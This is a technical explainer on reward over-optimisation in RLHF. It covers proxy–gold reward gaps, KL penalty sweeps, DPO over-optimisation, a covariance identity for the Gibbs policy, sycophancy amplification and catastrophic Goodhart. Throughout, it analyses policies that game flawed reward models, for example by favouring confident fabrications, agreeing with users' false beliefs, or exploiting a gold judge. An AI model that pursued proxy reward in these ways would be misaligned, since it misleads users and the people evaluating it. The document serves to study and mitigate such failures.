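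Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in the only two sizes compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although a more capable policy could plausibly exploit a flawed proxy sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training.

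Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Since best-of-n is nearly optimal for its divergence, the PPO policies must have been well short of the Gibbs optimum. A policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting reward. For example, replacing "okay" with "all right" increases the divergence but may leave both the gold and proxy rewards unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a wider gap between the two rewards at first and later reached a higher gold peak.

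### The penalty sweep

The KL coefficient was zero in all of these RL runs. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using a range of coefficients, and plotted proxy and gold reward against KL divergence. At a given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty only made the divergence level off earlier, so the run ended at an earlier point on the same curve. They compare this effect to early stopping, where an unpenalised run is halted partway through.

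The proxy curves differed. If an unpenalised run passes through 20 nats and a penalised run settles there, the penalised policy has a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty thus widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given divergence, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. The sweep is evidence for the opposite, since the penalty increased the overestimate of quality without increasing gold reward.

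The proxy result agrees with maximum-entropy theory, since a penalty that draws training towards the Gibbs policy should increase the proxy reward per nat of KL divergence. Some of the runs must have been off the Gibbs path, because that path has only one proxy reward at each divergence.

The theory did not predict the gold result. If every run had finished at its Gibbs policy, the end points would automatically have shared a gold curve, since each coefficient would pick out a point on one path. The sweep's result was stronger, because policies with the same divergence had the same gold reward even when one had a higher proxy reward. This is an empirical finding about these models, and another proxy could behave differently.

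In this experiment, β determined where training ended but did not raise the peak. The penalty can still be useful, because a penalised run can settle before the turning point, while an unpenalised run continues past it unless someone stops it. Choosing either β or a stopping time well requires knowing where the turning point is, and the proxy reward alone can't show this because it keeps rising past that point.

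Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size. They mostly used default settings for PPO, and they ran the sweep with only one policy size and one proxy size. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift away from the reference even when β is zero. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

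Later work suggests that PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update, is not always enough to prevent over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with objectives that leave out the reference policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually over-optimised, even with a clipping range as small as 0.0001. A KL penalty controlled optimisation reliably, although the outcome depended on its coefficient.

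### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Because DPO has no separate reward model, one might hope that it leaves nothing to over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three work on the same margin m, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, but they use different losses:

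| Method | Loss | Effect of a larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | always lowers the loss |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | raises the loss once m passes 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | makes no difference once m passes 1 |

They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons, with seven values of β for each method and size. Instead of a gold model, they used GPT-4 to judge whether each trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts were better than those in the dataset, and measured quality by the share of wins.

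Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three methods. Lower values of β led to larger divergences. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with the loosest constraints performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, and their win rates then fell as their divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same settings and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was least affected, and at the largest size it showed little or no over-optimisation. This fits an argument made when IPO was introduced, that DPO does not really enforce its KL constraint because its loss always falls as the margin between preferred and rejected responses widens.

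Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d = √KL, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve in √KL that rises and then falls, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

DPO is known to exaggerate any preference for longer answers, so Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length explained the decline in win rate by adding a length correction to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the curve of win rate against divergence, but the decline remained and may have become worse. At low divergences the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They also found that length alone predicted the implicit reward best in small models and at small divergences. They hypothesise that a model relies on the simplest feature available when it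 has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

Over-optimisation is possible here because the recorded preferences leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives those two responses. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them is optimal, but so can be one that puts nearly all of it on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability onto unseen sequences at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

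Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern again with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, using a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), DPO-type methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization* also introduces a method that adds importance weights and a penalty to DPO. With this method, divergence levelled off at about 30 nats. The paper compares the penalty's effect to early stopping, as Gao and colleagues had done for PPO.

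### Later experiments with gold models

Several groups have since repeated Gao's design with newer models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the KL penalty with a method that steers the policy away from tokens unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied story writing, using reward models that read two stories and output a verdict. It trained the policy by online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of the policy's own responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* did not train the policy, but selected or reweighted 8,192 of its responses to each prompt.

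| Study | Gold model | Proxy models | Policy | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M–3B | 1.2B and 6B | best-of-n, PPO |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B | 70M and 160M | 410M | PPO, β = 0.0001 |
| Dai and colleagues | 8B | 774M–2.7B | 7B | PPO, with and without a KL penalty |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 70B | 0.6B–4B | 4B | best-of-n, Gibbs reweighting |
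| Raychev and colleagues | 32B | 0.6B–14B | 0.6B–8B | online DPO |

Later experiments have also found that the gold reward rises and then falls. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and ended below its starting point. Dai and colleagues saw over-optimisation in most of the methods they compared.

Later studies also found benefits from larger proxies and more data. Wolf and colleagues got higher gold scores from their larger proxy, and the best results from pooling comparisons from every round. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the peak gold reward rose steadily as the number of comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, and the pattern was almost the same for best-of-n and Gibbs reweighting. Raychev and colleagues found gains even when the reward model was much larger than the policy.

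Validation performance has been a poor predictor of which reward model will train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict with ones that give only the verdict. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among checkpoints of one reasoning model, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of model also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is evidence against the idea that equal validation loss means equal robustness.

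The finding about policy size is less secure. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters suffered no immediate damage at similar KL divergences. With the reasoning reward models of Raychev and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320. Larger policies may exploit flaws sooner, but they may also just move further per step, and Gao's claim was about KL divergence, not steps.

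Gao and colleagues had also used their RL formula to predict the benefit of retraining the proxy during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the gain becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

A second round then adds 0.69·b·d to the gain, a third 0.41·b·d and a fourth 0.29·b·d. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing improvements, which levelled off after about three rounds. But their most reliable runs restarted the policy from the reference in every round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. Runs that continued from the last policy did worst, because a policy that had over-optimised early did not recover.

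There is less direct evidence on the penalty sweep. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for a method based on soft Q-learning, and the two methods traced nearly the same curve of proxy reward against divergence, but the experiment did not measure gold reward. Dai and colleagues measured gold reward at several coefficients and found that the penalty kept it rising only close to the starting policy, while their own method kept it rising at larger divergences. The gold reward curve that Gao's runs shared across coefficients is therefore not a limit on every method, and a method that changes which responses the policy moves towards can reach a higher gold reward at the same divergence.

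Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to where the proxy reward model is reliable. It agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons on responses containing only tokens that its training data made plausible, and in 58.1% on other responses. KL divergence does not distinguish between the two kinds of response. They also tested a method that holds the proxy reward near a preset threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

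Raychev and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The smallest produced the stories that the gold model rated highest, peaking at 1,122 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, compared with 357 over most of the run at β = 0.1, although 0.02 slightly beat 0.01. The most likely explanation is that every run was still on the rising part of its gold curve. They smoothed their KL divergence records, so the sweep cannot show whether runs with different coefficients followed the same gold curve.

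The gold model could also be exploited. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line. When a different model judged 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of reward model, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. A gold model in these experiments is another learned reward model, so a policy that scores well on it may still have drifted from what readers would choose.

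## When true quality rises and falls along the Gibbs path

In most experiments with gold models, the gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. We can work out when an exactly optimised policy should behave this way by following the Gibbs path, the sequence of Gibbs policies as η increases from 0. Along this path, the possible responses stay the same, but some become more common and others rarer, depending only on the proxy reward.

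### The covariance identity

For a single prompt, the mean gold reward at inverse temperature η is

E[g] = Σ π_ref(y) g(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z.

Differentiating with respect to η brings down a factor of r in the sum, and differentiating 1/Z subtracts the mean of r. The result is

dE[g]/dη = E[g r] − E[g] E[r] = Cov(g, r),

where every average is over the current Gibbs policy's responses. Putting r in place of g gives the variance, which is the earlier result for the proxy reward. The gold reward rises as long as the better responses tend to have the higher proxy scores, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero on its way to becoming negative.

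The KL divergence grows at the rate η Var(r), so the gold reward gained per nat is

dE[g]/dKL = β × Cov(g, r)/Var(r).

The ratio on the right is the slope of the best straight line for predicting g from r. Suppose β is 0.1 and, among the policy's current responses, those that score one point higher on the proxy have gold rewards 0.3 points higher on average. If the policy moves slightly further along the path, proxy reward rises at a rate of 0.1 points per nat of KL and gold reward at 0.03.

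The covariance has to be measured on the current policy's responses. Testing a reward model on the reference policy's responses gives the slope of true quality only at the start of the path.

The Gibbs policy multiplies the reference probabilities of all responses with the same proxy score by the same factor, so their relative proportions and average quality stay the same at every penalty strength. Let m(r) be the mean gold reward of the reference policy's responses with proxy score r. The gold curve depends only on m and the distribution of proxy scores under the reference policy, so two reward models with very different flaws will produce the same curve if both of these match.

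With many prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model may correlate well with quality across a dataset only because it gives high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one. That correlation adds nothing to the slope, because changing the policy does not change which prompts it receives.

### Errors that leave the gold reward rising

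Suppose that g and r are jointly Gaussian for a given prompt, with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_g and σ_r. Then m(r) is a straight line with slope ρσ_g/σ_r. The mean proxy reward rises by ησ_r², so the mean gold reward rises by ρσ_gσ_r η. Since the divergence is η²σ_r²/2, this equals

gold gain = ρσ_g √(2 KL).

With ρ = 0.5 and σ_g = 1, the gain is 1 point at 2 nats, 2 points at 8 nats and 5 points at 50 nats, and it has no turning point. Halving the correlation quadruples the divergence needed for the same gain, but a poor proxy still leads to improvement as long as ρ is positive. The gold gain also keeps rising whenever m is a rising straight line, whatever the distribution of scores, because it is then a fixed fraction of the proxy gain.

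Now suppose that r = g + e, where e is an error that is independent of quality under the reference policy. The weight exp(ηr) splits into exp(ηg) × exp(ηe), so the Gibbs policy reweights quality and error separately and they remain independent. Therefore

Cov(g, r) = Var(g) + Cov(g, e) = Var(g),

which is never negative. As long as Z is finite, random error of this kind can never make the gold reward fall, however large it is. The mean gold reward is even the same as if training had used g itself at the same β.

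The error does increase the divergence. If quality and error are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward rises by 2 points and the proxy by 4, with a divergence of 4 nats. Training on g would have achieved the same 2-point gain with a divergence of 2 nats. The other 2 nats come from favouring responses that the proxy overrates.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain over-optimisation by the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bid in an auction to exceed what the item is worth. The example just given shows a winner's curse, because the proxy overstates the improvement by 2 points, but the gold reward never falls. The curse therefore explains a gap between proxy and gold but is not enough to explain a decline in gold.

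Best-of-n lacks this protection from independent errors. Suppose half of all responses are good (g = 1) and half are bad (g = 0), and the reward model adds 2 points to one response in a thousand at random. Best-of-10 returns a good response 99% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so only 76% of the time, because the winner is often the only response with the bonus, and that response is as likely to be bad as good. By n = 10,000 the rate is back to 99%, because several responses usually have the bonus and the best of them is good. On the Gibbs path, the share of good responses is e^η/(1 + e^η), which rises steadily as η increases.

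### Errors that make it fall

In general, Cov(g, r) = Var(g) + Cov(g, e), so the gold reward falls only if Cov(g, e) < −Var(g). This means that among the current policy's responses, the error must grow by more than one point, on average, for each point of quality lost.

This can happen even if such errors are very rare at the start. Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt are of three kinds:

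| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward (r) | Gold reward (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Confident fabrication | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The Gibbs policy at several values of η then has these properties:

| η | β | Share of fabrications | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Cov(g, r) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
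| 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 0.625 | 3.9% | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 43.5% | 1.84 | 0.10 | −0.96 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 85.4% | 2.71 | −0.71 | −0.50 | 5.57 |

At first the policy mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, so the gold reward rises. But the ratio of fabrications to good responses grows by a factor of e² for every unit increase in η. The covariance reaches zero at η = 1.56, when fabrications make up less than 4% of responses. Beyond that point the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls, because the fabrications do more harm than the good responses can offset.

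This reward model would look excellent if it were evaluated on the reference policy's responses. Its scores correlate with the gold reward at 0.97, and in pairs of responses that differ in quality, it scores the better one higher 99.6% of the time. A test set of 500 randomly drawn pairs would contain one misjudged pair on average.

Making the fabrications rarer delays the turning point, but not by much. If they appear once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand, the gold reward peaks at η = 3.9 (β = 0.26) instead of η = 1.56 (β = 0.64), and the peak is higher, at 0.97. Because the weights are exponential, the turning point depends roughly on the logarithm of how rare the fabrications are.

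Over-optimisation can occur even when the reward model's errors are unbiased, if their spread depends on quality. Suppose half of the responses are good and always score 1, and half are bad, with normally distributed scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is right for both groups. The total weight of the good responses grows as exp(η) and that of the bad ones as exp(η²/2), so the log-odds of a good response are η − η²/2. The share of good responses rises from 50% to 62% at η = 1, returns to 50% at η = 2, and falls to 18% at η = 3. The spread could easily depend on quality in practice, since a reward model may be least consistent on strange responses that its training data did not cover.

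A gradual decline in reliability has a similar effect. Let the proxy scores be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the mean gold reward at score r be sr − cr², which rises at first and later falls. Since the Gibbs policy moves the scores up by √(2 KL) without changing their spread,

gold gain = s√(2 KL) − 2c KL.

This has the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. It peaks when the average proxy score reaches s/(2c), the score at which quality is highest. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.05, that is five standard deviations above the reference average. The policy reaches this peak at 12.5 nats, gaining 1.25 points, and loses the whole gain by 50 nats. The reference policy scores that high about once in 3.5 million responses, so a sample of ordinary size would not show the reversal. The match does not prove that real reward models have a quadratic relation to quality, because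 other relations could give similar curves over the range Gao and colleagues tested.

### How many turning points there can be

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that a rise followed by a fall is one of only a few possibilities. Their theorem concerns any family of distributions with a single strength setting, such as the n in best-of-n. It requires that a stronger setting always shift probability towards higher proxy scores, so that the ratio of the stronger distribution to the weaker one rises with the score. It also requires that the rate of change of each response's log-probability rise with the score, and that the gold reward be bounded. The theorem concludes that the mean gold reward has at most one turning point, which leaves four possible shapes:

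- steady improvement
- a rise and then a fall, which they call reward hacking
- a fall and then a rise, which they call reward grokking
- steady decline

They apply the theorem to best-of-n and to exponential families, which include the Gibbs policy.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the three-response example gains a fourth response with a probability of one in a billion, a proxy reward of 6 and a gold reward of 2. The mean gold reward still peaks at about 0.76 and falls to −0.38 at η = 4, but it then climbs to 1.95 at η = 6, where the policy puts almost all its probability on the fourth response. This example satisfies all the theorem's conditions, but its mean gold reward has two turning points. The earlier best-of-n example, in which the share of good responses went from 99% to 76% and back to 99%, also has two.

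The proof relies on a result by Samuel Karlin that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution shifts. But Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the gold reward multiplied by the rate of change of the log-probability, a product that changes with the strength setting.

Karlin's result implies that the policy's mean gold reward has at most one turning point along the Gibbs path if m(r), the mean gold reward at each proxy score, has at most one peak or dip. If m has a single peak, then for any level c, m(r) − c changes sign at most twice as r increases, from negative to positive to negative. The policy's mean gold reward minus c can then change sign at most twice as η increases, in the same order. Because this holds for every c, the policy's mean gold reward can only rise and then fall. It is therefore reasonable to expect a single turning point when a reward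 model becomes steadily less reliable above some score, but a model with several distinct flaws can produce several turning points.

Even if the curve for each prompt has one peak, the peaks can fall at different values of η, so the average over prompts may have more than one peak. The average can also keep rising while the policy gets worse on a minority of prompts.

The identity also shows which of the four shapes to expect. At η = 0, whether quality rises or falls depends on the covariance over all the reference policy's responses. Under very strong optimisation, it depends on whether the highest-scoring responses are better or worse than those just below them. Khalaf and colleagues give the same rule for strong optimisation, but they say the initial direction depends on whether quality rises at the very lowest scores. Their own illustration contradicts this. Its gold reward is proportional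 to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the share of responses with a lower proxy score. Quality is flat at the lowest scores, so under their rule it would decline steadily. Instead, the mean gold reward rises from 0.19 for a single draw to 0.68 for best-of-12, then falls back to the single-draw level by best-of-156.

### Locating the peak from gold scores

Anyone with gold scores for a sample of responses can calculate where the turning point lies without training a policy. HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, converts each proxy score to its percentile u, estimates the slope of the mean gold reward at any strength setting by reweighting the sample, and searches for the setting where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this happens when the covariance between the gold reward and log u is zero among the selected responses. Khalaf and colleagues also treat soft best-of-n, which draws n responses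 and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(ηu). In that case, the slope is zero when the covariance between the gold reward and u within a set of n draws, weighted by those probabilities, averages to zero across sets.

For the Gibbs policy, the corresponding calculation weights each sampled response by exp(ηr) and finds the η at which Cov(g, r) is zero. It fails when the sample lacks the responses that cause the decline. In the three-response example, a sample of 300 has about a three-in-four chance of containing no fabrications, in which case the estimated gold reward would keep rising as η increases.

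Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of further responses and keeps the best. When the reward is the percentile, they find that its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the Gibbs policy with the same average reward. Best-of-Poisson can therefore sample from something very close to a Gibbs policy with little compute. That policy is not necessarily the one RLHF aims for, because converting scores to percentiles changes the Gibbs policy, although it doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. A fabrication that scores 3 when good responses score 1 is far ahead on the original scale but only slightly ahead in percentiles, so the percentile version favours it much less.

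In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the top responses, where they reversed it. The gold reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

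Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the proxy's errors came from training. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses, in some cases with 25% label noise, and trained Pythia proxies of 44 million parameters on these labels, with four random seeds for each setting. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, and they found the value of n at the peak with an ordinary hyperparameter search. With others, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to keep the reference policy unchanged.

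These experiments confirm that the peak can be located from gold scores, but they do not offer a way to find it from proxy scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues list the need for gold scores as a main limitation. They suggest getting them once, for calibration, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for regular use.

### Sycophancy and other traits

The identity holds for any property of a response, not just its quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies the same reasoning to whether a response agrees with a user's false belief. For this yes-or-no trait, let M₁ be the average of exp(ηr) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and M₀ the average over those that correct the user. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, so agreement increases exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. If the reference policy almost never agrees with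 a falsehood, even a large ratio raises the probability of agreement only slightly.

Weak optimisation favours the group with the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores in each group dominate, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that a few extreme ones can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose scores are Gaussian and agreeing responses average one point less than corrections, but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The log of M₁/M₀ is then −η + 0.625η². At η = 1, optimisation cuts the odds of agreement by about 31%. Above η = 1.6 it increases them, and at η = 3 it multiplies them by nearly 14. A developer who tested only weakly optimised models would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

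If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' choices, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one. Rare, strong preferences can outweigh common, mild ones in this average. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would make agreement less common.

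To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the paper took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, it instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The difference in average score therefore predicted the direction of change, even though the responses used to measure it came from a different model. Responses written on instruction may not resemble a model's spontaneous ones, however, so the 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to what RLHF would do.

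The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop the increase in agreement. The correction subtracts β log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every agreeing response whenever that quantity is positive. This quantity is the difference between the soft values of the two groups, and in the Gaussian example at η = 3 it is 0.875 points. Agreement then stays exactly at the reference policy's rate, and of all policies that do not increase agreement, the corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected Gibbs policy. The paper does not test the correction in training. Applying it would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against the detector could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

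### The same identity for real training steps

A real training run need not follow the Gibbs path, but a related identity holds for any update. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define ω as the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and response, the change in its average level is

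change in trait = Cov(ω, trait),

with the covariance taken over the policy's responses before the update. They recognise this as the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. A full formula has a second term for traits whose value can change within the same response, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity.

For a jump from the reference policy to the Gibbs policy, ω is exp(ηr)/Z, and the equation becomes the covariance formula used for sycophancy. For a very small step along the Gibbs path, ω is approximately 1 + Δη(r − E[r]), where Δη is the change in η, and the equation becomes the identity at the start of this section.

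Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. They used a form of GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the share of correct hints varied across runs from 10% to 90%. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured sycophancy on 512 separate questions as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

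Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The reward did not refer to hints, but with four options, a hint that is right half the time is more likely to be correct than a random guess, so following hints correlated with being correct. The sum of the covariances from each update closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy.

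This agreement shows that the covariance can be estimated accurately from a modest number of samples. Soubki and colleagues calculated ω from the updated model, and the equation is true whatever the update did, so the agreement doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the rise. A forecast requires knowing ω before the update. The Gibbs formula gives ω from the reward and β, provided that training reaches the Gibbs policy.

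## Why a small KL divergence does not bound the damage

The KL penalty limits an average log-ratio, which can stay low while a few responses become vastly more likely. If the reference does something with probability q, a policy can always do it with a KL divergence of only log(1/q) nats. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment are therefore enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 responses.

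Much smaller divergences do limit the damage if gold rewards lie between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in mean gold reward to √(KL/2), which is 0.1 points at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit is a full point, the whole reward range, so it rules nothing out. If a rare response can do unlimited harm, even a tiny nonzero divergence doesn't limit the damage.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

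In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct such a policy, they choose a high score t, raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the probabilities of the rest slightly. Each of these high-scoring responses scores more than t, so together they add roughly c points or more to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. With heavy tails, log(1/q)/t tends to zero as t rises, so the divergence does too, however large c is.

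Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Three policies then get the same gain at very different prices:

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

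If the proxy reward has a light tail under the reference policy, a policy can't gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence stays small. Let q be the probability that a sample from the reference policy scores above a threshold t. If q falls as e⁻ᵗ, raising the expected proxy reward by one point by moving probability above the threshold adds about 1 nat of KL divergence, however high the threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence added per point grows in proportion to t.

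If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with a near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy has nearly the same mean gold reward. It can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and be hardly any better than the model it started from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this catastrophic Goodhart. The outcome can be worse only if the gold reward has a heavy lower tail. In that case, the same theorem, applied to harm instead of proxy reward, gives policies with arbitrarily large expected harm at a negligible divergence.

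Increasing β does not help. With heavy tails, Z is infinite for every β, and so is the upper limit on the score, β log Z. Any policy with a finite score can therefore be improved on, and there is no Gibbs policy for training to approach.

Strictly speaking, this cannot happen to a language model with a maximum response length. It has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges this and treats a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it looks heavy-tailed over a wide enough range. The Gibbs policy exists in this case but can be very sensitive to β. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a score of 1,000, while all the others score about zero. The Gibbs policy gives that response 1% of the time at β = 62, half the time at β = 48 and 99% of the time at β = 40.

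The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also study selection that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the mean quality of the selected responses falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality rises without limit.

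They prove a similar result for the KL penalty. When error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality is unbounded, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that independent errors never lower the gold reward along the Gibbs path.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think training is likely to find them under a fixed KL budget. They argue informally that once extreme responses supply most of the proxy reward, using divergence on those responses would raise the proxy reward more than using it to improve ordinary ones.

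### How heavy the tails are

Whether this matters for RLHF depends on how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. "Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were somewhat heavier-tailed than normal and hard to classify. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are much closer to what a reference policy produces, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

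A sample of 16,000 gives little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so this test covers only about the first 10 nats of optimisation. To look further, the researchers used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only about 0.02 points. That is reassuring about this string, but the search ignored whether the text was plausible and covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

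Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the errors may still depend on quality. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward fell under optimisation, which the light-tailed theorem rules out if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the errors probably depend on quality, though it allows that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open models.

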